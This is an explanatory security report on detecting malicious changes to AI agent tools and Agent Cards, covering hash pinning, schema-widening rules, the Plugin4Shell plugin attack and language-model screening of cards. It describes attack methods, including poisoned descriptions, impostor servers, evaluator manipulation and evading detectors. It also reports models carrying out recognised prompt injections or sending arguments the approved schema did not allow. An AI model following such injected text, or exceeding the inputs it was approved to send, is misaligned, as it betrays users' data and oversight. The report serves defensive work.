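A host can keep its own record of what someone approved and check every later copy against it. Security engineers call this *pinning*. It doesn't matter who signed the new copy, so pinning can catch a malicious update from the rightful provider, which would pass a signature check. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the fields to protect, such as the description, the endpoint and the input schema.
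2. Convert them to a canonical form, so that differences in layout disappear.
3. Compute a *hash* of the result, which serves as the fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns text of any length into a code of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.
4. When someone approves the definition, store the hash and a record of which server sent the definition.
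5. Repeat the first three steps on each new copy before the model reads it.
6. Use the copy if the hashes match. If they differ, hold it back until someone approves it.

The host should save the approved text as well as its hash, because the hash shows only that the text changed. Whoever decides on the new version needs to read the old wording beside it. ETDI builds a similar comparison into signed versions, but unlike pinning, it needs the provider's cooperation.

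### What a partial fingerprint misses

Suppose the booking agent's provider changes one thing at a time. The codes below are invented and shortened to four characters, and bold marks a code that differs from the approved one.

| What the host hashes | Approved card | Only the description changes | Only the endpoint changes | Only the order of the fields changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 4f1c | **9b07** | 4f1c | 4f1c |
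| Endpoint | 82ae | 82ae | **17d3** | 82ae |
| Whole card, in canonical form | d2e8 | **71aa** | **c35d** | d2e8 |
| Whole card, exactly as received | a310 | **5e92** | **0cf7** | **b84d** |

A host that hashed only the description would miss the changed endpoint and send guests' payment details to the new server. If it hashed only the endpoint, it would pass the new description to its model unchecked. Hashing the card exactly as received catches both changes, but it also interrupts bookings when the provider's software writes the same fields in a different order.

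Canonical form can also remove differences that matter. Software that sorted a card's list of endpoints, for example, would hide a change in which server gets the work first. The usual canonical form avoids this by leaving lists in their original order.

The developer jkelly-dev1, in *hardened-mcp-server*, tested 20 versions of this procedure on MCP tools, combining four choices of fields with five ways of normalising them. Each version faced eight malicious changes and three harmless ones. This was a personal learning project, and eight hand-picked changes can't give a realistic detection rate, but the differences between versions are informative:

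| What went into the hash | Malicious changes caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description, with the text tidied | 1 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| Every field that MCP defines, in canonical form | 6 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The whole definition, in canonical form | 7 of 8 | 1 of 3 |
| The whole definition, in canonical form with the text tidied | 6 of 8 | 0 of 3 |
| The whole definition, exactly as received | 7 of 8 | 3 of 3 |

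The version in the top row covers what a typical approval dialog shows. It missed seven attacks and raised no false alarms, so an administrator would have had no reason to doubt it.

"Tidying" means removing invisible characters and extra spaces before hashing. It prevented one false alarm about spacing, but it also hid an attack that used invisible characters to display the description in a different order from the one the model reads. It is probably better to ask an occasional unnecessary question than to miss such an attack.

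All 20 versions failed to detect an attacker's edit to a document that the tool's input schema referenced by web address. The edit left the definition itself unchanged. The Stitch skill had the same weakness. A host can refuse to approve definitions that depend on outside documents, or fetch those documents and hash them as well.

jkelly-dev1 then tested whether the five changes outside the text a reviewer sees would affect a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each received the altered and unaltered definitions six times. Most of the changes had no measurable effect. The main exception was an added field for a callback address, which neither model filled in. Claude Opus 5 refused the request all six times, while GPT-5.6 Terra called the tool every time and included an argument that the approved schema had not allowed.

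Another of the five changes made the host copy an access token into a part of the web request that intermediate servers can read. The model was not involved, so a cautious model would not have prevented this, and neither would a careful review of the description. This is a good reason to hash the whole definition.

The host also has to link each hash to the right server. In the same project, a second server took the name of an approved one and offered an identical tool. When the hash was stored under the server's own name, both matched, so the impostor inherited the approval. Storing the hash under the launch command in the host's settings prevented this, because the impostor then counted as a new server. For a remote server, the host can use the web address in those settings instead.

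Finally, a host can compare definitions only when it fetches the tool list. jkelly-dev1 simulated twelve calls, 30 seconds apart, to a server that changed its tools after approval. A host that followed the server's five-minute cache lifetime made nine calls after the change before detecting it. Fetching the list before every call reduced this to zero, but required twelve list requests instead of two. During those nine calls, the model would still have had the approved text, so the new wording couldn't have misled it. But the host would have been sending data to a server that had already changed.

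### Software that holds or flags changes

mcp-context-protector is a program that runs between a host and an MCP server and carries out the whole procedure. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) explains that the security company designed it this way so that neither the host nor the server needs any modification. The program handles each kind of change differently:

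- **A new server:** it blocks every tool and withholds all descriptions until the user has reviewed and approved them.
- **A new or altered tool:** it blocks that tool and keeps the definition from the host, while approved tools continue to work.
- **Altered server instructions:** it blocks the whole server, because these instructions can affect how the model uses every tool.

Trail of Bits calls this approach *trust on first use*. The user decides whether to trust the first version, and the software then enforces that decision. If the user approves a first version that is already malicious, the software will keep accepting it.

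The program would have interrupted the WhatsApp attack at the second launch, when the fact-of-the-day tool's description changed. It would also stop a server that showed a clean definition during review and a malicious one to the host, because the two definitions would not match.

According to the documentation for Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector*, the program compares server instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas, ignoring the order of tools and parameters. It doesn't compare some other fields, such as the label that marks a tool as read-only. The program checks when a connection opens and again when the server sends a change notice. A malicious server can omit the notice, so in a long session the protection holds only if the program has compared every definition it passes on.

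Other tools have compared less of the definition. Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* advertised pinning as a defence against rug pulls, but *SchemaCaps* found that the version it tested hashed only the tool's description. When the researchers widened a tool's input schema without changing its description, mcp-scan gave no warning. It also used MD5, an old hash function that lets attackers construct two different inputs with the same hash. The developers removed pinning in version 0.4.6.

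Sample code from FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, has the opposite gap. It hashes the input schema but not the tool's description, so it would have missed the WhatsApp attack.

Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has an optional drift check that covers both. According to source code displayed by Socket, a software security company, the check hashes each tool's description, input schema and title with SHA-256, then lists which tools are new, missing or changed. The developer has to turn the check on, store the approved hashes and decide what happens after a mismatch. Logging the mismatch without blocking the tool does not protect the application from a rug pull.

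A check can also run too early to catch a change. mcp-warden compares a server with its approved record whenever developers propose a change to their project's code, and stops the build if the server has changed. This suits teams that want to review tools alongside their own code. But a remote server can change after the build, so the host also needs its own check at runtime.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked pin

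A host can store the right fingerprint and still run the wrong files if it never checks the files against the fingerprint. In September 2026, AIR, the firm behind the Stitch skill, disclosed that four popular coding agents had this flaw.

These agents install plugins, which are bundles of skills, tools and other add-ons, from marketplaces. Many plugins are stored in Git, a system that records a project's history as snapshots called *commits*. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character hash that depends on its contents. A marketplace can therefore review one commit, record its hash and tell every agent to install exactly that version.

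AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes how someone who controls a plugin's repository could get around this. Git also has *branches*, which are named lines of development, and it allows a branch name that looks like a commit hash. The attack worked like this:

1. The marketplace reviewed a plugin and recorded the hash of the approved commit.
2. The repository's owner created a branch with that hash as its name, put different code in it and made it the default branch.
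3. The agent asked Git for the hash. Git found both a branch and a commit with that name and chose the branch.
4. The agent installed the branch's code and reported that it had installed the approved commit.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, used slightly different Git commands and needed a different branch name, but the result was the same. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix that checks which commit is in the folder after the download and stops unless it matches the pinned commit.

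*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) notes that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also update plugins automatically by default. An attacker could therefore replace a harmless installed plugin without any action by the user.

AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked AIR's account against the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

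| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June. |
| OpenAI Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August. |
| GitHub Copilot | AIR reported no fix, and Digital Matters found none in the list of changes. |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product for most users and will not fix it. |

The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 did not mention the fix, so customers who read release notes to decide whether to update could not tell from them that this update mattered. Copilot's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to branch changes, but this attack showed that they were not.

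The flaw probably exposed far fewer agents than the millions AIR describes as vulnerable. An attacker needed control of a plugin's repository, and AIR acknowledges that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes. For every agent except Gemini CLI, the attack therefore required a plugin hosted outside GitHub. AIR sells a competing marketplace and says its customers were not affected, but the flaw itself is not in serious doubt, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their software.

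It is also realistic to assume that an attacker could control a repository. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills already in use had been vulnerable to hijacking through their repositories.

### Compatible updates that give an agent more power

Under strict pinning, someone must review every change, whether it corrects a spelling mistake or sends private data to a new destination. Trail of Bits warns that if servers change often, users will tire of the review requests and miss signs of an attack, or turn the protection off. It recommends that organisations with frequently updated servers have a central security team review the changes.

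*SchemaCaps* proposes asking less often. Its rule lets most updates through and stops those in which a tool's inputs give the agent new power.

The paper's main example is Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. In version 0.1.34, the tool `execute_command` accepted only a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional `shell` input, which let the agent choose the program that would interpret the command. Every request that worked before still worked, but a company that had allowed certain commands because they were safe in one shell could no longer be sure what they would do, since the agent could now run them in another.

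The example depends on two definitions:

- A change is **compatible** if every call that the old schema accepted is still valid under the new one.
- A change is **authority-widening** if the new schema allows a value that the old one did not, in an input that carries authority. Such an input can alter what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account it uses or how a command runs. A web address for results carries authority, while a limit on the number of results does not.

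In symbols, let *A*(*S*) be the set of calls that a schema *S* accepts, and let *V*(*S*) be the set of values that its authority-carrying inputs can take in those calls. Then:

- Compatible: *A*(old) ⊆ *A*(new)
- Not authority-widening: *V*(new) ⊆ *V*(old)

The new schema must accept every input the old one did to be compatible, but no others if it is to be safe. An omitted input counts as a value in this comparison. In the old version of `execute_command`, `shell` could only be omitted, so allowing any text there widened the tool's authority.

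The software can't reliably tell which inputs carry authority, so by default it treats all of them as if they did. When a server publishes a new definition, the rule works roughly as follows:

1. If the server's identity has changed, or the new definition drops a "read-only" label or adds a "destructive" one, suspend the tool and ask the user.
2. If the input schema is unchanged, accept the update.
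3. If the old schema contains rules that link several inputs, such as "give either an ID or a file path", ask the user, because the software can't check those inputs one by one.
4. Otherwise, check each input. Ask if it accepts any new value, has become optional or has a different default. Also ask if the update adds an input to a tool that previously rejected undeclared ones, or starts to allow undeclared inputs.
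5. If none of this applies, accept the update and use the new schema for the next comparison.

A provider can't bypass the rule by expanding what a tool is allowed to do in many small steps, because each accepted version allows no more than the version before it. The researchers proved this with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, assuming the software makes each comparison correctly.

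The table applies four rules to a version of the hotel search tool that rejects undeclared inputs:

| Change to `search_hotels` | Pin everything | Pin the schema | Compatibility rule | SchemaCaps rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider adds an optional address for sending results | Asks | Asks | **Accepts** | Asks |
| The provider adds a required passport number | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| The provider limits `city` to a fixed list | Asks | Asks | Asks | Accepts |
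| The provider rewrites only the tool's description | Asks | **Accepts** | **Accepts** | **Accepts** |

The passport example depends on the tool having previously rejected undeclared inputs. JSON Schema, the language of these definitions, allows undeclared inputs unless the author forbids them, and the `search_hotels` definition shown earlier does not forbid them. Under the paper's definitions, that tool could already receive a passport number, so adding a field for one does not expand what it can receive, and the rule accepts the change. In practice, the new field matters a lot, because a model is unlikely to send a passport number without it. Either kind of pinning would catch the change.

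The rule also flags a tool that loses its read-only label, but not one that gains it. A malicious provider would rather add the label to a dangerous tool, since some hosts use it to decide whether to request confirmation.

### How many approval requests each rule causes

To find out how often real tools widen, the researchers sampled MCP server releases from January 2025 to September 2026, taking at most 20 from each of the official reference servers and 15 of the most downloaded third-party servers. They installed all 657 releases and requested each one's tool list. Of these, 604 releases from 39 servers responded.

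The input schemas of existing tools changed 1,197 times between successive releases. The researchers classed 580 of these changes as compatible, but 412 of those (71%) widened at least one input. A developer who checked only for compatibility would have accepted all 412.

Most of those 412 changes were not dangerous, because the count includes changes to inputs that only limit or sort results. For a better estimate, two researchers independently judged whether particular inputs carried authority, and a third settled their disagreements. They found at least 76 compatible changes, or 13% of the 580, that added or widened an input with authority. Such inputs include a web address for results in Firecrawl (a web-scraping service) and a target project in GitLab (a software development platform).

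The researchers also counted how many changed tools each rule would have sent back for approval:

| Rule | Requests for renewed approval | Compatible widenings accepted without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | 0 |
| Compatibility | 617 | 412 |

The SchemaCaps rule triggered only 28 more requests than the compatibility rule, but it stopped all 412 widenings. It added so few requests because it ignores changes that only restrict a tool, which a compatibility rule flags because they break old calls. All four rules would also trigger requests for the 907 tools that later releases added.

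These totals count each tool separately, but a host could combine several tools on one approval screen. For example, a server for automating mobile devices added the same two inputs to 37 tools, which a sensible host would present as a single decision. The number of requests also depends heavily on the server. Pinning the whole definition would have produced about one request for every three updates of an official server, but about eight requests per update of a third-party server.

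Software could have cut the number further, to 413, by guessing from each input's name whether it carries authority. But about a quarter of the inputs flagged this way were harmless. The method also missed at least 40% of those that mattered, including one for extra data sent to a web address, so the researchers were right not to make it the default.

The sample consists mostly of popular servers, all of which run on the user's own computer, so the results may not hold for remote servers. The widenings that matter most also came largely from a few servers. Two servers accounted for 62 of the 84 changes flagged by the name-based method, and none of the 84 came from an official server. The study is good evidence that ordinary updates widen tools, but it can't show how common this is across MCP. The researchers did not find that any of the 76 changes was malicious.

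The researchers tested the rule itself more thoroughly. In a set of 600 artificial schema changes, an earlier version accepted 27 widenings without prompting the user. After the researchers fixed two errors, the rule caught every widening in that set and in a second one. It still prompted the user for about 46% of the changes that widened nothing, so users would face some unnecessary questions. The researchers have not yet tested the rule with real users, and their attack tests used a scripted program instead of a language model.

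### What current clients do

The researchers also looked at eight clients and scanners at the end of September 2026. To test those they could run, they built a server with a file-reading tool. During a session, the server removed a restriction on which files the tool could read and added an input for an outside web address, without changing the tool's name or description.

| Product | Evidence | What happened when an approved tool widened |
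|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript toolkit | Test | It sent a call using the new schema without asking. |
| MCP's Python toolkit | Test | It sent a call using the new schema without asking. |
| Vercel AI SDK | Test | It did the same by default. The optional check reported a change. |
| mcp-scan 0.4.2 | Test | It gave no warning. |
| VS Code | Source code | Approvals continue, because they are tied to the tool's name. |
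| Claude Code | Documentation | It refreshes the tool list, and its permission rules go by tool name. |
| Claude Desktop | Documentation | Not determined |
| Cursor | Documentation | Not determined |

None of the eight was observed or documented to ask for approval again. The test results are the most reliable, but the three toolkits are components, and developers who build applications with them can add an approval step. The findings for VS Code and Claude Code are more worrying for ordinary users because these are finished products. However, the researchers did not run either one, and Claude Code may not behave as documented.

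### The cost of ignoring descriptions

Of the 2,004 requests that full pinning would have caused, 807 were for tools where only the description or title had changed. The SchemaCaps rule accepts such changes, which is a large part of its advantage. This is also a serious weakness, because an attacker would most naturally put instructions for the model in the description, and the rule would have let the WhatsApp attack through without a request.

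*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that an attacker could also put instructions in the descriptions of individual inputs. Rewriting a description doesn't change the values an input accepts, so a rule based on accepted values would miss the change, but pinning the schema would catch it.

A host could combine the two methods by applying the SchemaCaps rule to inputs and pinning all descriptive text. In the researchers' sample, this would have caused at least about 1,450 requests (645 + 807), and more if some accepted schema changes came with new wording. It would have reduced requests by at most 28% relative to full pinning, compared with 68% for the rule alone. Most of the rule's reduction therefore comes from leaving descriptions unchecked. Automated screening could reduce how many text changes people have to read, but it introduces its own errors.

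Full pinning has another small advantage: it can give the customer a reason to retest a server whose behavior has changed. A provider that changes what its server does may also edit the description or tighten an input in the same release, and pinning flags that release even though the visible edit is harmless. If the provider leaves the definition identical, no rule in the study detects the change in behavior.

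### Applying the comparison to Agent Cards

Pinning works on an Agent Card without much adjustment, since the card is a JSON file with a standard canonical form. The SchemaCaps rule is harder to apply because a card has no input schema listing the values a host may send. The card describes the agent's skills in prose, and the host sends messages. If the booking agent began to require passport numbers, the request might appear as a new sentence in a skill's description, or only in the agent's replies. A set comparison can't determine whether one sentence requires more data than another.

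Some fields do have enough structure for a similar rule. A host could treat the parts of a card like this:

- **Name, description, skills and provider:** hold any change to the text.
- **Endpoints:** hold a new address or a new order of preference, and accept the removal of a backup address.
- **Login settings:** hold a new login address or a request for wider permissions, and accept narrower ones.
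- **Input formats:** hold a new format, such as file uploads, because it lets the host send new kinds of data.
- **Signatures:** verify them separately and leave them out of the hash, since a provider that replaces its key will sign the same card again.

An extended card for logged-in customers needs its own approved record. Without one, the host would either report a mismatch at every login or skip checking the text its model will receive.

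The study examined no Agent Cards, so its counts can't be used to predict how many requests this would cause. Each update would probably cause fewer, because a card describes one agent while an MCP server may publish dozens of tools. Requests about endpoints should be rare enough for an administrator to look at each one, since few of the MCP servers in Kraishan's registry data had moved to a different host.

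## Screening changed descriptions for malicious content

A marketplace with thousands of cards may not have enough people to read every changed card that a fingerprint comparison holds back. It can run changed cards through a screening program first and send only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SECCARD, a program that screens Agent Cards, and tested part of it on real cards.

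### How SECCARD examines a card

SECCARD has three layers:

1. **Format check:** the program confirms that the file is valid JSON and has all eight required fields. This removes error pages and other files that aren't Agent Cards.
2. **Fixed rules:** the program extracts all the card's text, replaces lookalike characters with ordinary Latin letters and searches for warning signs. Each sign adds to a severity score. A total below 3 means benign, 3 to 7 suspicious, and 8 or more malicious.
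3. **Language-model judge:** a separate language model reads the main text and labels the card benign, suspicious or malicious.

The rules check for seven warning signs: instructions addressed to a model, boasts and unsupported figures, risky actions such as moving money, suspicious web addresses, hidden characters, very long descriptions, and skills that share few words with the agent's description.

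The judge has no tools, memory or continuing conversation, so a malicious card might trick it into giving the wrong label but can't make it send anyone's data anywhere. Separating the judge from the host's model also helps because a model can recognise an attack and still carry it out. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) observed Claude Sonnet 5 identify malicious tool descriptions as prompt injections and then make the harmful call. When a separate judge gives the label, ordinary software can withhold the card before the host's model reads it.

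The judge receives only the name, description, provider, skills and some of the web addresses, and only the first 6 kilobytes of that text. This is enough for more than 95% of the public cards the researchers collected. But an attacker could put instructions after the cut-off, or in a field the judge never receives, such as the description of a login method. The fixed rules do search those places. It would be safer for the host to give its own model only the text the judge received.

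SECCARD lets each host decide how to combine the rules' score with the judge's label. The published tests evaluate only the judge, so they don't show how much the rules add.

Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of a simpler rule-based scanner for MCP tools suggest that rules alone would miss many attacks. Their scanner looked for instruction-like wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of 45 attack scenarios, all because of the wording check, and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Some attacks escaped the wording check by presenting the instruction as a policy or writing it in another language, and others put it outside the description. Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that reasonably told the model to use a related tool instead.

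*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that no single feature separated malicious tool descriptions from harmless ones, and that the distinction depended on the overall context. SECCARD's rules are broader than Shaikh and Montaruli's, so they may catch more, but they have the same basic difficulty.

The researchers designed SECCARD around ten types of attack, in three groups:

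| Group | Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| **Influence the choice of agent** | Indirect injection | Gives the host's model an explicit order |
| | Ranking manipulation | Uses exaggerated or unsupported claims to win work |
| | Evaluator manipulation | Asks the screening program for a favourable verdict |
| **Misrepresent abilities** | Skill deception | Advertises a skill that differs from what the agent does |
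| | Skill chaining | Lists skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Adds a skill that doesn't fit, such as cryptocurrency transfers by a hotel agent |
| **Evade detection** | Unicode tricks | Disguises text with lookalike or unusual characters |
| | Context pollution | Buries an instruction in a mass of irrelevant text |
| | URL pivot | Points the host to a deceptive address |
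| | Metadata gaps | Leaves out or contradicts details that a checker needs |

### What the public cards contained

Two people independently labelled each of the 310 cards from the researchers' census of 36.1 million domains, using only the card's text and without seeing SECCARD's results. They agreed on 300 and settled the other 10 by discussion. All 10 disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. The final count was 282 benign cards, 27 suspicious and 1 malicious.

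The malicious card advertised an agent that analyses cryptocurrencies. Its description mixed ordinary sales claims with a sentence directing anyone who recommends such agents to put this one first. The fixed rules rated the card suspicious, while language-model judges rated it malicious. The example is mild because the sentence promoted the agent and did not request data. A marketing department might have written it without considering it an attack.

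The census found no public card whose text was an open attempt to steal anything. It took only one copy of each card, so it can't show whether any had changed after approval. The labels also don't cover what the agents did when called.

Kraishan searched the source code of 14,353 MCP servers for hidden instructions, also found none, and calculates that overt poisoning affects at most about 0.03% of servers. The true limit is probably nearer 0.1%, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only about a third of the code repositories. It could also have missed disguised instructions. Even so, both studies suggest that malicious descriptions are rare in public catalogues, so most of a screening program's alarms may be false.

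### How nine judges performed

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave nine language models the same instructions and tested each as the judge. They measured *recall*, the share of bad cards that the judge caught, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless cards that it flagged. There were three tests:

- **Public cards:** the 310 cards from the census, with the 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one counted as bad.
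- **Planted attacks:** 600 altered copies of 60 benign public cards, with one copy of each card for each type of attack. The 60 originals served as harmless controls.
- **Synthetic cards:** 260 bad cards written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. This set had no harmless cards, so it gives no false-positive rate.

| Judge | Public cards: recall | Public cards: false positives | Planted attacks: recall | Planted attacks: false positives | Synthetic cards: recall |
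|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 5.0% | **97.0%** | 1.7% | **92.3%** |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 28.4% | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 45.7% | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.7% | 17.0% | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 82.1% | **0.7%** | 68.8% | **0.0%** | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.4% | 44.0% | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% |
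| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 46.5% | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4% | 14.9% | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% |

GPT-5.5 was the best judge overall. It flagged one of the 60 controls, a false-positive rate of 1.7%, but 60 cards are too few for a precise estimate. On the public cards, it caught 25 of the 28 bad ones and flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones (5.0%).

The 5.0% figure is the better guide to practice. The 60 controls came from the same public cards as the full set, yet all nine judges flagged a smaller share of them. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the controls and 25.9% of the full set, a bigger gap than a random sample would normally produce, so the controls were probably easier than typical cards.

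Ranking manipulation was hard for many judges to detect, presumably because it resembles ordinary advertising. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of these attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 57%, and Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each caught 17%. A marketplace that switched to a cheaper judge could lose most of its protection against ranking manipulation while still catching many other attacks.

The strongest judge's results are encouraging, but the attacks followed the same ten types that SECCARD was designed to detect. The researchers did not test attackers who keep rewriting a card until the judge accepts it, which anyone with access to the same model could try.

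Scanners for skills face a similar trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested them on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. Sentry Skill Scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills but flagged 937 harmless ones, while Snyk Agent Scan flagged 82 harmless skills but caught 28.7% of the malicious ones. The scanners' ranking almost reversed when the researchers counted only skills found in the wild, so a good score on a mixed test set is a poor basis for choosing a scanner.

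Combining scanners doesn't easily solve the problem, because their results often differ. According to *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills, and at least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them. For 6,032 of those, only one scanner flagged the skill. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would have removed nearly a third of the total.

### How many false alarms a marketplace would get

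Suppose a marketplace lists 10,000 Agent Cards. Today 200 of them change, and one of those changes is malicious. These figures are invented. The expected number of false alarms is the number of harmless cards multiplied by the false-positive rate. With GPT-5.5's results on planted attacks, this gives:

- **Changed cards only:** 199 × 0.017 ≈ 3.4 false alarms
- **All cards:** 9,999 × 0.017 ≈ 170 false alarms

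Screening only the changed cards has the same 97% chance of catching the malicious card as screening every card, but it gives reviewers far fewer false alarms to check. About one alarm in five is genuine, compared with about one in 176 when every card is screened. The table also shows GPT-5.5's results on public cards.

| Judge's performance | Cards screened | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
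|---|---|---|---|
| 97.0% recall, 1.7% false positives | 200 changed | 3.4 | 22% |
| 97.0% recall, 1.7% false positives | All 10,000 | 170 | 0.6% |
| 89.3% recall, 5.0% false positives | 200 changed | 10 | 8% |
| 89.3% recall, 5.0% false positives | All 10,000 | 500 | 0.2% |

Screening only the changed cards saves work because the marketplace doesn't recheck the same harmless text every day. A marketplace that screened every card but kept a record of the ones its reviewers had cleared would get most of the 170 false alarms on the first day and far fewer afterwards.

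The calculation also holds only if the malicious card is among the changed ones and the comparison detects every change. Screening changed cards would miss a card that was already malicious when the marketplace listed it, or an agent whose program changed but whose card did not. Honest edits must also set off alarms no more often than honest cards in general. They may well set off more, since companies often edit descriptions to help sell their agents.

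Another assumption is that the other 9,999 cards are plainly harmless. In the census, GPT-5.5 flagged 39 of the 310 cards once the suspicious ones are included. At that rate, reviewers would receive about 25 alerts from the 200 changed cards and about 1,260 from all 10,000, even if almost none were attacks.

One malicious change a day is also far more than the public evidence suggests. With one a month and the same number of honest edits, screening the changed cards would produce about 100 false alarms for each attack. But the assumed 200 edits a day may be too high. Kraishan's data include 16,627 changes in about eleven months, or roughly 50 a day, in a registry that had grown to 21,643 servers. Fewer edits would mean proportionally fewer false alarms.

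A detector for malicious Python packages kept the workload manageable in two trials. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial on 91,949 PyPI packages, with the detector tuned to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Each day, it found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms. In the second trial, the detector monitored 1,596 packages used by one large company at a false-positive rate of 10% and raised just over one false alarm a day.

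A company that has approved only a few agents can tolerate a judge whose false alarms would overwhelm a large marketplace. If the company uses 20 agents and each changes its card once a week, a 5% false-positive rate means about one false alarm a week.

### Showing the judge what changed

The marketplace also has the approved version of the card, and giving the judge both versions could improve its decisions, though this is untested for Agent Cards. SECCARD judges one card at a time, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave the study of attackers who change their cards over time to future work.

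Comparing the new card with the approved one could prevent repeated alarms about text that reviewers have already accepted. If the booking agent's approved description claims the widest choice of hotels in Europe, a judge that reads only the new card may flag that claim after every small edit. A comparison would also make a malicious addition easier to notice, for example when the only new sentence requests the user's other travel documents.

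*MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five skill scanners on 28 clean skills and 36 compromised versions of them. No scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the compromised versions, and most of the risks the scanners reported were already present in the clean skills. Ignoring content carried over from the clean skills would have removed many irrelevant alerts but would not have found these attacks, because the malicious instructions were in images and the scanners mainly read text and code.

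The judge should still see the whole new card, with the changes marked, because a new skill may be dangerous only in combination with an old one, as in skill chaining. Shen and colleagues also warn of gradual drift, where a series of small changes turns a harmless tool into a malicious one without any single change raising an alarm. A judge that compares each version only with the previous one could miss this, so the marketplace can keep the last fully reviewed card and compare every later version with it too.

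The closest test of this idea used software updates. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues gave language models only the new code in each update and asked whether it was malicious. Their software first put both versions into a standard layout and removed repeated code, which shortened the input by about 95% on average.

All three models tested flagged all 209 malicious samples. GPT-4o raised the fewest false alarms, flagging 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates (0.4%), while Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 75. The researchers then ran GPT-4o on 7,661 new updates to popular packages over almost three months. It flagged seven, none of which they found to be explicitly malicious. Seven alerts in that time are little work to review, but the trial couldn't show whether GPT-4o would catch a new attack.

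The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks because 163 of the 209 samples were malicious copies of legitimate packages, apparently from a single campaign. Most of the others came from a public collection of past attacks that the models may have seen in training. Wyss and colleagues could also evade all three models by spreading malicious code through a large update and disguising it in small steps. However, when they added text telling the models to report the update as harmless, every model treated that text as a sign of malice.

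The study did not compare accuracy on new code with accuracy on whole packages, so it does not show that isolating the changes made the models more accurate. Agent Cards are also mostly prose, where an attack may be harder to distinguish from an advertisement than it is in code.

Repeating the experiment on descriptions would be fairly easy. Shaikh and Montaruli found that none of the twelve agent frameworks they examined compares successive versions of a tool's description, and they plan to add change detection to their scanner tests. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues already have 600 pairs of original and altered cards, but every alteration is an attack, so a judge that flagged all changes would get a perfect score. A useful test also needs honest edits, such as new cities or a corrected price. Kraishan's registry data could supply some, since it includes 3,242 servers whose descriptions changed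 between versions. Someone would first have to check that those edits were harmless.

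## Testing whether behaviour still matches

If an operator changes only the program behind a card, neither screening nor pinning can detect the change. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this limit for SECCARD. To notice such a change, the customer has to examine what the service does.

A host can check whether a tool's behaviour has changed by recording its answers when someone approves it, sending the same inputs later, and comparing the two sets of answers. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for MCP tools and measures how often it fails.

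### How ProbeID compares answers

1. **At approval**, software generates valid inputs from the tool's schema, including extreme values and every listed option. It sends them to the tool and stores the inputs and answers as a *bank*.
2. **At each later check**, it secretly draws a random sample from the bank and sends those inputs to the tool now in service.
3. It removes fields that normally change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, and puts the rest in a standard layout.
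4. It scores the difference between each new answer and the recorded one, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), and averages the scores.
5. It accepts the tool if the average is low enough. Otherwise it *abstains*, and the host can block the tool or ask someone.

As with pinning, the check trusts whatever it recorded at approval, even if the tool was already giving malicious answers.

The third step can also hide a real change. The list of fields to remove includes `date` and `id`, so a booking tool could return the wrong arrival date in a field named `date` and still pass. Developers would need to adapt the list to each tool.

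The average score is the tool's *distance* from its record. Suppose a unit converter returns five fields, and an altered version gets one of them wrong for 80% of inputs. Each wrong answer scores 1/5, or 0.2, so the distance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Chen and colleagues also tested a stricter score that counts any difference as 1, which would give a distance of 0.8 in this example.

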